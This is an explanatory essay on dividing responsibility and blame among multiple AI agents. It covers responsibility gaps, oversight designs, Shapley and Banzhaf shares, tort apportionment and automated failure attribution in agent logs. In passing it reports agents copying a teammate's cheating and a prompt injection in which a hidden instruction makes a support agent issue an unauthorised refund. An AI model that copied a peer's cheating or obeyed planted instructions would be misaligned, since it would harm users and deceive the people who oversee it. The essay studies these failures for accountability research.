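Sometimes the problem is that too many agents are responsible. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both could have made the bill law, and each can blame the other. This sharing of responsibility is called diffusion. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study it in processes where agents act one at a time and see all earlier choices. They prove that any such process without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start.

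The reason is roughly that when the last agent to act could have changed the result, and an earlier agent could have steered away from it, both are responsible. To avoid this, the process must end with one agent choosing freely among all the outcomes. But having a dictator does not always prevent diffusion. Congress is a dictator in the American system, because it can override any veto, yet diffusion still occurs.

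Designers may also struggle to tell whether a system has gaps at all. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider agents that each act once in a fixed order, where a logical formula defines which combinations of actions are harmful. Ruling out gaps means confirming that, for every harmful combination, at least one agent could have prevented the harm whatever the later agents did. This problem is Π3-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than the NP-complete problems mentioned earlier. Ruling out diffusion is one level easier (Π2-complete), and so, surprisingly, is ruling out both at once. The check is quick if someone has already listed every possible sequence of actions, but 40 agents with two options each have more than a trillion sequences.

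### Making several agents responsible

Diffusion of responsibility looks less like a defect when the aim is to prevent harm, because every responsible agent could have stopped it. Mohsen and Naumov define peer k-oversight as a guarantee that at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. In their example, six factories discharge one after another into three lakes. Each lake is within reach of four factories, and its fish die only if all four discharge into it. If one AI agent chooses for all six factories, it can always spread the discharges evenly among the lakes, so it alone is responsible if fish die.

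Now suppose the company uses three agents. Red chooses for F1 and F4, Amber for F2 and F5, and Green for F3 and F6. If each lake has one load after the first three discharges, the fish are safe, because at most two more loads can reach any lake. Otherwise one lake has two loads, and only two of the remaining factories can reach it. Different agents run those two factories, and either can save the fish by using another lake, so both are responsible if the fish die.

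Two agents would be enough. If one runs F1 to F3 and the other runs F4 to F6, each can put one load in each lake, and then no lake can receive more than three. More generally, Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of control achieves k-oversight, a division among only k agents does too.

The proof assigns each point in the process a number, roughly how many separate mistakes it would still take to cause the harm. One move can lower the number by at most one, and there is always a move that does not lower it. One agent then controls every point numbered 1, another every point numbered 2, and so on up to k. A process that starts at k or above can reach 0 only if each of these agents makes a move that lowers the number when it could have made one that did not.

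An algorithm finds the numbers by working backwards:

1. Give 0 to every point from which harm is certain.
2. Give 1 to every other point from which a single move can reach a 0, and to any point that must lead to one already numbered.
3. Continue in the same way with 2, 3 and so on.

The number at the start is the largest k that any division of control can achieve. For the three factories it is 1, so no division of control could make two parties responsible every time. The running time is polynomial in the number of points, so it grows fairly slowly as the map of the process gets larger. This is consistent with Jiang and Naumov's hardness results because the map itself may be enormous.

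For the booking server, the number is 3. Suppose the agents ask for capacity in turn, up to 40 requests a second each, and three controllers decide how much to grant. The first decides while the total is 20 or less, the second while it is between 21 and 60, and the third while it is between 61 and 100. No single grant can skip a band, so the server fails only if all three controllers let the total rise out of their bands, and each is then responsible. But the first controller could have guaranteed safety only by holding the first two agents to 20 requests a second between them, when they may ask for 80, so that the last two could take the total no higher than 100. Strategic responsibility ignores the downsides of the alternative, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness takes them into account.

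Mohsen and Naumov suggest that two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and (k + 1)-oversight against k rogue agents working together. This assumes that the remaining agent does its job. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, and in Vaid's experiments, agents readily copied a teammate's cheating. Three responsible agents could therefore offer much less protection than three that fail independently.

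### Is the definition too generous?

In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a state board and the governor both support it. The board decides first, and if it refuses, nobody is strategically responsible for the execution. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, since the governor might have refused it, and the governor could not overrule the board. Jiang and Naumov use the case to show that acting in turn does not always close a responsibility gap. The case also counts against the definition of strategic responsibility, because the board escapes responsibility only because the governor might have done wrong.

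Other definitions would hold the board responsible. Under one, an agent "sees to" a harm if its action removes the last chance of avoiding it, as the board's refusal does. On the booking server, that agent is C if the agents start in the order A, B, C, D, because C's requests take the total from 80 to 110. In the reverse order, it is A. The definition identifies a responsible agent, but which one depends more on the starting order than on any agent's conduct.

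Mohsen and Naumov also describe second-order responsibility, which applies when nobody is strategically responsible but some agent could have ensured that somebody would be. If the board had supported clemency, the governor would have been responsible for any execution, so the board is responsible for creating the gap. F2 is likewise responsible for the gap in the two rows of the table where nobody is responsible for the dead fish. This idea seems useful for designers, who can look for the agents that can create such gaps.

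Neither idea helps when everyone acts at once. Suppose three agents vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all three vote to kill it. No single vote could have saved the cat or guaranteed its death, yet most people would blame all three agents. A best-effort definition also blames all three, because each could have voted to spare the cat, which might have helped and could not have made things worse. But it would also blame every deployer that sent even one request to the booking server, since sending none could only have made an outage less likely. This closes the responsibility gap, but it treats ordinary use of the server as a failure of effort.

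The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied decisions in which everyone assesses the options at once against fixed criteria. According to Jiang and Naumov's summary of this work, a process without gaps must be a dictatorship unless it allows "fragmentation", where different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte applied a best-effort definition of responsibility to the same type of decision and found the exact conditions for avoiding gaps. According to Naumov and Tao, those conditions do not mention dictators, so the link between avoiding gaps and concentrating power depends partly on how responsibility is defined.

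### Blaming the group itself

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents and can be responsible as groups. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List writes that an agent must have something like beliefs about its surroundings, something like goals, and the ability to act on them. Companies and states qualify, List argues, because we cannot explain their behaviour well without treating them as agents. Pedestrians on a street do not qualify, and neither do workers who strike together, even though the workers coordinate.

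In an October interview, *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), List applied this to swarms of AI agents. He compared them to corporations, which the law can hold liable even when no employee, manager or board member is. If nobody can trace a harm to particular people, he said, society has to either treat it like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame, or find some way to close the gap in responsibility. But he noted that while a court can take a corporation's assets, it is unclear what the equivalent penalty would be for a group of AI agents.

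Storrs-Fox argues in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* that blaming a group need not excuse its members, because we can blame both. Britain's National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients because many doctors, managers and politicians made mistakes. Storrs-Fox thinks we should hold many of them responsible for their own parts. But each may deserve only a little blame, because they contributed little, worked under pressure or did not fully understand what was happening. Those small amounts may not add up to blame that matches the harm, and only the state as a whole is fully culpable. This argument works better for blame than for penalties, since a fine paid by an organisation may never reach the people who made its decisions.

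Replacing some of a group's members with AI agents could weaken its responsibility. Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable only if it can apply some grasp of right and wrong to what it does, and that a company gets this grasp from its human members. If AI agents take over the relevant jobs, the company may no longer be culpable for what those agents do. We also can't always blame the remaining humans as a separate group, because they may have no more shared purpose than the left-handed employees of a large company.

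AI agents might also form a group agent without anyone intending it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes counting several agents as one if treating their joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts what they do. Its example is a common design for learning systems in which a critic learns to predict rewards and an actor learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. Neither part aims directly at the reward, but together they behave like one agent that does. The goal has to help predict the behaviour, because any behaviour is consistent with an agent that is indifferent to what happens.

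The four agents on the booking server would probably fail this test. Each serves its own deployer, and assuming that they share a goal would not help predict their traffic. They are more like List's pedestrians than a company, so there is no group agent to blame for the outage. Group responsibility better fits a swarm that one company has organised for a purpose.

List argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them capable of moral agency, or if a person or organisation has agreed to take on the liability, or both. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring moral AI asks too much of engineers, and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. Da Silva also argues that agreements to take on liability can fill a gap in responsibility only by relying on rules about group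 responsibility that need their own justification. For the booking server, such an agreement would have to specify in advance which of the four deployers pays, or how they divide the $120,000.

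## How does the Shapley value divide blame?

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published what is now the best-known formula for dividing a joint cost. Friedenberg and Halpern use it to divide a group's blame among its members, and it can also divide the $120,000 bill for the booking server. If the four agents started one at a time, the one whose arrival brought the server down would pay for the whole outage. Each agent's Shapley value is its average payment over every possible starting order.

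Four agents can start in 24 orders. If A comes last, the other three have already brought the total to exactly 100, which the server can handle, so A overloads it. The same goes for B. If C comes last, A, B and D bring the total to 110, so the server fails when the third of them starts, which could be any of the three. The same happens with A, B and C if D comes last.

| Last to start | Orders | A tips the server | B tips it | C tips it | D tips it |
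|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

A and B each make the server fail in 10 of the 24 orders, so each owes 10/24 of $120,000, or $50,000. C and D each make it fail in two orders, so each owes $10,000. The orders are hypothetical, so nobody needs to know which agent actually started first.

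Written as a formula, it is:

share of agent i = sum over groups S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of agents, |S| is the number in the group S, and v(S) is the harm S would cause with everyone else absent. The sum covers every group without i, including the empty one. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so 4! is 24. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S start before i. C adds harm to only one group, A and B together, and the fraction for that group is 2! × 1! / 4!, or 1/12, so C's share is a twelfth of $120,000, or $10,000.

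### The conditions behind the formula

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing a cost meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole loss.
- Null player: an agent that would add nothing to the harm, whatever group it joined, owes nothing. If C had sent only 20 requests a second, it could never have tipped the server over and would have owed nothing.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group owe the same.
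- Additivity: dividing two losses separately gives the same result as dividing them together.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, argue that the first three conditions match ordinary legal principles. The victim recovers exactly the full loss, a person who caused nothing pays nothing, and people who contributed equally pay equally. They defend the fourth condition, additivity, with an example in which polluters A and B harm one fish farm, and B and C harm another. Under an additive rule, each polluter owes the same total whether a court hears one case or two. Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, use similar conditions to divide compensation among companies that fixed prices together.

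Anyone who dislikes the result therefore has to say which condition to give up. Symmetry is probably the easiest to question. If D's deployer had read a warning about the server's limit and C's deployer had not, most people would blame D's deployer more. But each would still owe $10,000, because their agents send the same traffic.

### Counting groups, or counting requests

The Banzhaf index, which began as a measure of voting power, counts groups instead of orders. For each agent, the investigator looks at the groups the others could form and counts those for which the agent is decisive, meaning the group would be safe without the agent but not with it. The other three agents can form eight groups, including the empty one. A is decisive for three of them: B with C, B with D, and all three together. C and D are each decisive only for A with B. So A and B owe 3/8 of the loss each, or $45,000,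 and C and D owe 1/8 each, or $15,000. These shares happen to add up to $120,000, but Banzhaf shares need not add up to the loss.

Charging by volume would be simpler, since it needs only a traffic log. A and B each sent 40 of the 140 requests, so they would owe about $34,300 each, and C and D would owe about $25,700 each. But this method treats every request as equally harmful, even though the damage depended on passing a threshold.

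The Shapley value depends on the threshold, which sometimes produces odd results. Suppose a fifth agent, E, sends one request a second. A, C and D together send exactly 100, and so do B, C and D, so E's request would push either group over the limit. E would owe $12,000, more than C or D owed before E arrived. If the cost were divided by volume, E would owe about $850. E's deployer would probably struggle to see the larger bill as a fair measure of anything it did.

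Small changes in the server's capacity also change what each agent owes. If the server failed above 99, or only above 110, each agent would owe $30,000. The Shapley value is more stable here than the but-for test, but A's bill would still fall by $20,000 because of a limit its deployer did not choose.

### Running two agents instead of one

A deployer can also change its share of the blame without changing its traffic. If A's owner replaces A with two agents that each send 20 requests a second, the total is still 140 and the server still fails.

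| Who pays | Shapley, one agent | Shapley, two agents | Banzhaf, one agent | Banzhaf, two agents | Volume, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's owner | $50,000 | $36,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $34,300 |
| B's owner | $50,000 | $48,000 | $45,000 | $37,500 | $34,300 |
| C's owner | $10,000 | $18,000 | $15,000 | $22,500 | $25,700 |
| D's owner | $10,000 | $18,000 | $15,000 | $22,500 | $25,700 |
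| Total | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $127,500 | $120,000 |

When A's owner splits its agent into two, it saves $14,000 under the Shapley value because neither agent is now decisive alone. Removing one still leaves 120 requests a second. C and D have done nothing new, but each pays $8,000 more, which covers that saving and a $2,000 saving for B. Under the Banzhaf index, A's owner gains nothing from the split, but the shares now add up to $7,500 more than the loss. Shares based on volume stay the same.

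Splitting an agent does not always lower its owner's bill. If C's owner replaced C with two agents sending 15 requests each, the bill would rise from $10,000 to $12,000. But a deployer that knew the other agents' rates could work out in advance whether splitting would save money, and software agents are easy to copy.

One remedy is to count each deployer as one participant, however many agents it runs. The investigator then needs to know who owns each agent, and grouping the agents changes the amounts owed. If one company ran both C and D, it would owe $40,000 as a single participant sending 60 requests, twice the combined amount for C and D as separate participants. If one company ran both A and B, it would owe $80,000 instead of $100,000. The formula can't determine how to group the agents, because all four conditions assume the list of participants is already set.

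### When better behaviour brings more blame

Dividing credit for a success is much like dividing blame for a failure. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists several projects that use Shapley-style shares to divide rewards among AI agents during training. If agents or their developers respond to these shares, it matters whether an agent that behaves better always gets less blame.

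*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies agents that share a goal and act over many steps. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and their combined actions determine the team's reward and affect the situation it faces next. The blame to divide is the gap between the highest reward the team could have expected and the reward its actual behaviour earns.

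For every group of agents, the researchers ask how much better the team could have done if that group had acted as well as possible while the others behaved as they did. On the booking server, this means asking which groups could have prevented the outage, instead of which would have caused it. If an agent's best option was to send nothing, the Shapley values are still $50,000 each for A and B and $10,000 each for C and D.

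They then prove that no method can have all four of these properties:

- It is efficient, so the blame adds up to the whole gap.
- It is symmetric, so agents that could have improved things equally get equal blame.
- It is invariant, so an agent gets no blame if it could not have added to the improvement that any group could make.
- It is performance-monotonic, so an agent never gets more blame for behaviour that leaves the team no worse off, provided the others behave the same.

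The proof needs only two agents, which each choose 0, 1 or 2 once. The team earns 0.9 if at least one agent chooses 1. Otherwise, it earns 2 if at least one chooses 2, and nothing if both choose 0.

1. Suppose both agents choose 0. They earn nothing and could have earned 2, so there are 2 units of blame to divide.
2. Either agent could have fixed this alone by choosing 2. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets 1 unit.
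3. Now suppose the first agent chooses 1 and the second still chooses 0. They earn 0.9, so the blame to divide is 1.1.
4. The second agent could not have improved on this alone. It also adds nothing to what the first agent could do, since the first could have reached 2 by itself. By invariance, the second agent gets no blame.
5. The first agent therefore gets all 1.1 units. It has improved the result, and its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1.

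The Shapley value has the first three properties, so it must sometimes violate the fourth. A designer who wants to assign all the blame without blaming any agent more for improving has to drop symmetry or invariance, and both are hard to give up.

### Average participation

Triantafyllou and colleagues relax efficiency instead. Their method, called average participation, works like this:

1. Take a group of agents and work out how much the team would have gained if that group had acted as well as possible.
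2. Divide the gain equally among the members of the group that matter, meaning those with a Shapley value above zero.
3. Do the same for every possible group, and average the results. With n agents there are 2^n − 1 groups, leaving out the empty one.

In the two-agent case, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73 when it improves. The researchers can guarantee such a fall only when the change doesn't affect which agents matter. Here the second agent stops mattering, but the first agent's blame still falls. The drawback is that some of the loss goes unassigned. On the booking server, A and B would owe $30,000 each and C and D $22,000 each, for a total of $104,000, leaving the victim $16,000 short.

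The researchers tested the methods in two simulations. In the first, two agents control one character on a grid of 64 squares, some of which carry heavy penalties. One agent steers, and the other, the overseer, can override it for a small penalty. The steering agent has a 40% chance of following the best route. Otherwise it relies on its own estimates of the penalties, which are sometimes wrong. The researchers varied the overseer's estimate of this 40% chance.

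The overseer does best for the team when its belief about the agent it supervises is correct, so a performance-monotonic method should blame it least at that point. Average participation did this, as did marginal contribution, a simpler method that blames each agent for whatever it could have improved alone. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not, so under either one an overseer could reduce its own blame by acting on a false belief.

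The second simulation concerned coordination. Four agents moved through a network with two levels, and each chose the upper or lower level at every step. The team gained a point if enough agents chose the lower level and lost a point otherwise. All four always chose the upper level, so they always failed. The researchers gave the agents weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and ran four versions in which success required at least one, two, three or four agents to switch to the lower level.

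In the version where any agent could have fixed the problem alone, marginal contribution assigned each of them the whole loss, so the total blame was four times the loss. Where at least two agents had to change together, it assigned no blame to anyone. C and D had the same excuse, since neither could have saved the server without the other. The Shapley value's shares always added up to the whole loss. With the weights in the two-agent version, the Banzhaf index's shares add up to 125% of it.

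Average participation never assigned too much blame, but the total it assigned fell as more agents had to coordinate. Its formula assigns the whole loss when a change by one agent is enough, a third when at least two must change, and a fifteenth when all four must. It therefore assigns the least blame in the cases most like harm in which no agent broke a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose.

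### Gaps in the record

These calculations assume that the investigator knows how each agent behaved. In the experiments, calculating the shares from a best guess typically gave some agents more blame than they deserved. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The investigator calculates an agent's blame for every kind of behaviour that fits the evidence and assigns the agent the lowest figure.

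Suppose A's log is damaged, and we know only that A sent between 30 and 40 requests a second. If A sent more than 30, the shares are the usual $50,000 each for A and B and $10,000 each for C and D. If A sent exactly 30, no three agents could have overloaded the server, and all four owe $30,000 each. Under the rule, each agent owes the lower of its two figures, so A and B owe $30,000 each and C and D owe $10,000 each. These shares total $80,000, which leaves $40,000 unassigned.

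The rule is attractive when the alternative is punishing an innocent party, but less so to a victim who still has a bill to pay. The researchers also warn that too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. If a deployer keeps its own logs, losing them can also reduce the amount it owes.

### The cost of the calculation

Four agents form 15 non-empty groups, 20 agents form more than a million, and 30 form more than a billion. In the network simulation, calculating Shapley values for four agents whose behaviour was known took about 2 seconds on a laptop. The cautious version took about 92 seconds because it had to find the lowest figure for each agent.

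An investigator can avoid most of this work by sampling. A program draws orders at random, notes which agent causes the harm in each, and averages the results. With 10,000 random orders, the estimate for C would usually be within about $700 of the true $10,000. Drawing four times as many orders would halve the error. Sampling works less well for very small shares. If 1,000 identical agents share a loss, each one would be expected to cause the harm in only about 10 of 10,000 random orders, and the actual count could easily be 6 or 14 by chance.

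Finding out what a smaller group would have done is harder. This takes only addition for the booking server, but for a team of agents that exchange messages, it may mean running the team again without some of its members. Sampling still requires many such runs.

### Sharing damages in tort

A tort is a wrong, such as carelessness, for which the victim can claim compensation. When several people commit a tort together, a court may have to decide how they share the cost, often after one of them has paid the victim. Dehez and Ferey proposed using the Shapley value for this in *How to share joint liability* (2013) and developed the idea in two articles in 2016.

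One of their examples has almost the same structure as the booking server case. Three firms carelessly release a chemical into a pond, where more than 75 units will kill the salmon. The first firm releases 50 units and the other two release 30 each. Only the first passes the but-for test, so a court that relied on the test would hold it liable for the whole loss. The Shapley value assigns it two-thirds of the loss and the others a sixth each. Ferey and Dehez consider this fairer, because the first firm could not have killed the fish alone.

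Another of their examples shows a limit of the method. A railway bridge collapses under 16 units of weight, and a train weighs 10. One person has left a load of 6 units on the bridge and two others have left 3 each. With the train, the first load was enough to cause the collapse, and so were the other two together, so nobody passes the but-for test. The formula again gives shares of two-thirds, a sixth and a sixth. But the person with the heaviest load could have caused the harm alone and could not have prevented it alone, while the reverse was true of the firm with 50 units in the earlier example. An engineer would want to know which situation had arisen, but couldn't tell from the shares.

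The method fits more naturally when harms happen one after another. In Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, the first wrongdoer causes some damage, a second makes it worse, and so on, and none of the later damage would have happened without the earlier wrongs. Each new piece of damage is then a cost for the person who added it and everyone before them to share equally. If three people add damage of d1, d2 and d3, they owe:

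- first: d1 + d2/2 + d3/3
- second: d2/2 + d3/3
- third: d3/3

If a court thinks one party was more at fault, it can replace the equal shares with weighted ones. The authors find this pattern in the English case of Webb v Barclays Bank. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, fell on the badly maintained forecourt of her employer, the bank. A hospital then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal put the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the damage from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all the damage from the fall and a quarter of the damage from the amputation, £81,947 in total, and the hospital trust for the remaining £84,006.

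That is exactly a weighted Shapley value, but the match provides less support than it seems to. Ferey and Dehez set two conditions for a fair judgment. Any group of wrongdoers should pay for at least the damage they would have caused without the others, and for no more than the damage their participation added. When one harm follows another, every judgment that meets both conditions is a weighted Shapley value for some set of weights. A court that meets the conditions will therefore match the formula whether or not its judges reason that way.

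In the booking server case, the two conditions conflict with the Shapley value. A, B and C would have caused the whole loss without D, so they must pay all of it and D must pay nothing. By the same reasoning, C must pay nothing. Only A and B can pay, in any proportion, so the $10,000 Shapley shares for C and D break the rule that nobody should pay more than the damage they added. In the pond case, the only judgment that meets both conditions charges the first firm for everything, which the other 2016 article describes as hardly fair. One of the authors' own principles therefore has to be given up when harm depends on a threshold.

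Ferey and Dehez's method also assumes that a court can put a price on the damage and work out how much each group of wrongdoers would have caused. One number for each wrongdoer is enough when harms follow in sequence, but otherwise the court may need a figure for every group. For diseases caused by asbestos, where nobody can tell exactly what a smaller exposure would have done, they suggest using the expected damage. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses probabilities, and notes that some earlier Shapley-based work on groups of agents assumed that outcomes were certain. If the server had only a 50% chance of failing at 110 requests, but always failed at 140, A and B would owe $40,000 each and C and D $20,000 each. Ferey and Dehez aim for fairness after the event, and accept that the payments may not give people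 the best incentives to avoid harm.

### Compared with what conduct?

Each of these figures depends on what the investigator assumes an absent agent would have done instead. Ferey and Dehez assume that the people outside a group had not acted wrongfully. That works for the polluters, who were all careless. But all four booking agents kept to their limit, so if "not acting wrongfully" means following the rules, the imagined situation is the same as the real one. The server still fails with 140 requests, and there is no wrongful damage to divide. A court could divide the damage this way only if it found that someone was careless despite keeping to the limit.

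The $50,000 and $10,000 shares instead compare each agent's conduct with sending nothing. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining what groups of AI agents do, lets the investigator choose any standard behaviour for the agents outside a group. Suppose the standard is 25 requests a second, the cap that would have been safe for four agents. The total is exactly 100 when all four follow it, so any one agent that exceeds it brings the server down, and each agent owes $30,000. If the standard is 20 requests, A and B owe $40,000 each and C and D owe $20,000 each. C's share can therefore double or triple even though the facts are the same. Sending nothing is a severe standard for a service that exists to receive requests, but an investigator who chooses any other figure has to justify it.

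The investigator also has to decide how the other agents would have reacted. Suppose that on a quieter day B, C and D send 60 requests a second between them, and A adds 35. The server can handle the combined 95, but it slows down, and the other three respond by resending 15 requests a second. The total reaches 110 and the server fails. The outage would not have happened without A, so A passes the but-for test.

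An investigator can separate out the part of A's effect that passes through the other agents. First, the investigator adds A's requests while keeping the others at the 60 they would have sent without it. The total is 95 and the server stays up, so A's requests don't directly cause the outage. Then the investigator lets the others respond as they really did, and the server fails. All of A's effect therefore passes through the requests the other agents resent. A's deployer could argue that the other deployers' instructions to resend caused the outage, and those deployers could reply that their agents would have had nothing to resend without A's requests.

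## Can software find the responsible agent in a log?

Tracing the resent requests took only a little arithmetic. But when a team of agents built on language models fails at a task, the log can run to more than a hundred steps of text, and an expert may need half an hour to read it. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for the agent and step that caused the failure, a problem they call failure attribution.

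Most of this work uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*:

1. Find a step in the failed run where an agent made a mistake.
2. Replace the mistake with a correct action, leave the earlier steps as they were, and let the later steps follow from the correction.
3. If the task now succeeds, the mistake was decisive.
4. If several mistakes were decisive, choose the earliest. The agent that made it is the responsible one.

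This is the but-for test applied to single steps, except that only a mistake can count as a cause and only the earliest decisive mistake gets the blame.

### Scores on the Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built the first standard set of test cases, called Who&When. It contains 184 logs from teams that gave wrong answers to practical questions, many of which required web searches. Software assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the decisive mistake in each log. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first choices and settled those by discussion. They judged what a correction would have changed, without rerunning the teams.

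The simplest method is to give a language model the log and ask which agent was responsible and at which step. With GPT-4o, showing the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent and was right 53.5% of the time. Showing one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the short logs, when the model did not have the right answer to the team's question, showing one step at a time did worse than random guessing (15% against 19%). On the longest logs, every method scored close to zero.

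The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many logs. Across all the Magentic-One logs, each method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive mistake. That helps a developer decide what to repair first, but it would not settle a dispute about one incident.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39% of long ones. Claude Opus 5 found the right agent in 82% of long logs. These percentages seem to come from only about half of the benchmark, including 28 long logs, so a difference of a few points between models may come from a single log.

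Part of the difficulty may be that a model's written answer leaves out information present in its internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models as the models read the logs. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the step in 48% of short logs, while the model's written answers were right in at most 14%.

### Tracing how an error spread

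A wrong answer at the end of a log is often only a symptom of something that happened much earlier. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, deal with this by turning the log into a map of what depended on what. A language model does most of the work:

1. It divides the log into subtasks, and records what each agent observed, thought, did and produced.
2. It links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used.
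3. It writes down what a successful result would look like for each subtask.
4. Working back from the end, it picks out the subtasks that fell short, then the agents within them, then the steps.
5. It checks whether each suspect step had sound inputs. If so, the error began there. If not, the search moves further back.
6. It drops any error that the team later corrected.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) follows the path of the error more closely. Its method starts at the step where the failure became visible and collects every step that fed into it. It then goes through those steps in order, marking where an error entered and where agents passed it on, changed it or corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents kept repeating the same thing without progress. Each search proposes at most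 two suspects, and a model then judges which repair would have rescued the task. Without the search for spreading errors, accuracy on long logs fell from 33% to 2%.

Wang and colleagues also give results for FAMAS, an older method that runs the failed task many times and looks for statistical patterns. FAMAS uses about eight times as much text per long log as their method. The table shows how often each method found the exact step.

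| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, given the right answer (Zhang and colleagues) | 26% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 46% | 39% |
| FAMAS, given the right answer | 24% | 41% |
| Dependency map, given the right answer (Wang and colleagues) | 52% | 29% |
| Dependency map, not given it (Wang and colleagues) | 46% | 29% |
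| Spreading errors, not given it (Liao and colleagues) | 50% | 33% |

Liao and colleagues' method lets GPT-4o, an older model, do about as well as newer models that simply read the log. The best methods still miss the step in about half of the short logs and more than half of the long ones.

### Running the task again with one step changed

All the methods that only read a log have to guess what would have happened otherwise. A developer who can run the agents again can find out. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The harmful act is issuing the refund, but the agent had already made the decision one step earlier. Shah's software looks for that decision:

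1. Restore everything the agent had in front of it just before a given step.
2. Have the same model decide again at that step, and let the run continue from there.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the outcome is bad.
4. Do the same for every other step.

The model makes the decision again, so nobody has to specify the correct action. But repeating an early, irrelevant step also repeats every later decision, including the one that mattered, so the early step seems to matter too. Shah therefore selects the last step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference, because after that the agent is committed to the bad outcome.

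Testing one step at a time does not work well when two steps cause a failure only in combination. For such cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, applied to steps instead of agents. The software keeps some steps as they were, reruns the model for the rest, and measures how much each kept step adds to the chance of failure.

Shah checked this on an artificial three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published figures fit a case in which each of those steps goes wrong 30% of the time when rerun. If the software reruns both, the run fails 9% of the time. If it keeps one bad step and reruns the other, the run fails 30% of the time, and if it keeps both, the run always fails. Keeping a bad step therefore adds 21 percentage points to the failure rate if the other is rerun and 70 if the other is kept, an average of 45.5. The software's estimates were 44 and 45 points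 for the two steps, and about zero for the third.

The method has passed only artificial tests, where the cause was known in advance. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools, because an agent that repeated a refund with real ones would pay out the money again.

Replay can also miss a cause that nobody thought to vary. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) describes a payment agent that waits for confirmation, never receives it because the message was lost, and closes the case. The customer has paid but gets no goods. Sharma planted 365 losses caused by faulty message delivery in a simulated payment system. A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed all 365 losses, totaling $114,383, to the agent.

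Even when the software could also repair messages, repairing one fault at a time never found the cause in the 70 cases of redundancy, where either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. The but-for test misses C and D for the same reason. Searching for the smallest group of faults to repair together found the cause every time, with an average of 2.3 replays per case across the study. The Shapley value did equally well but needed 280 replays. Sharma's agents were fixed programs, which can be replayed exactly, but language models behave less predictably.

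### When experts disagree about the cause

A score on Who&When means little if careful people would mark different steps in the same log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they would, using 289 logs. Three experts worked independently for a total of about 346 hours and could mark as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16%, two marked 28%, and just one marked the remaining 56%.

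According to In and colleagues, experts disagree because they have different ideas of what the team should have done. One may expect it to search the web first, while another is happy for it to start by writing code. Some experts may also have marked minor errors more readily than others, so the figures probably overstate disagreement about the main cause.

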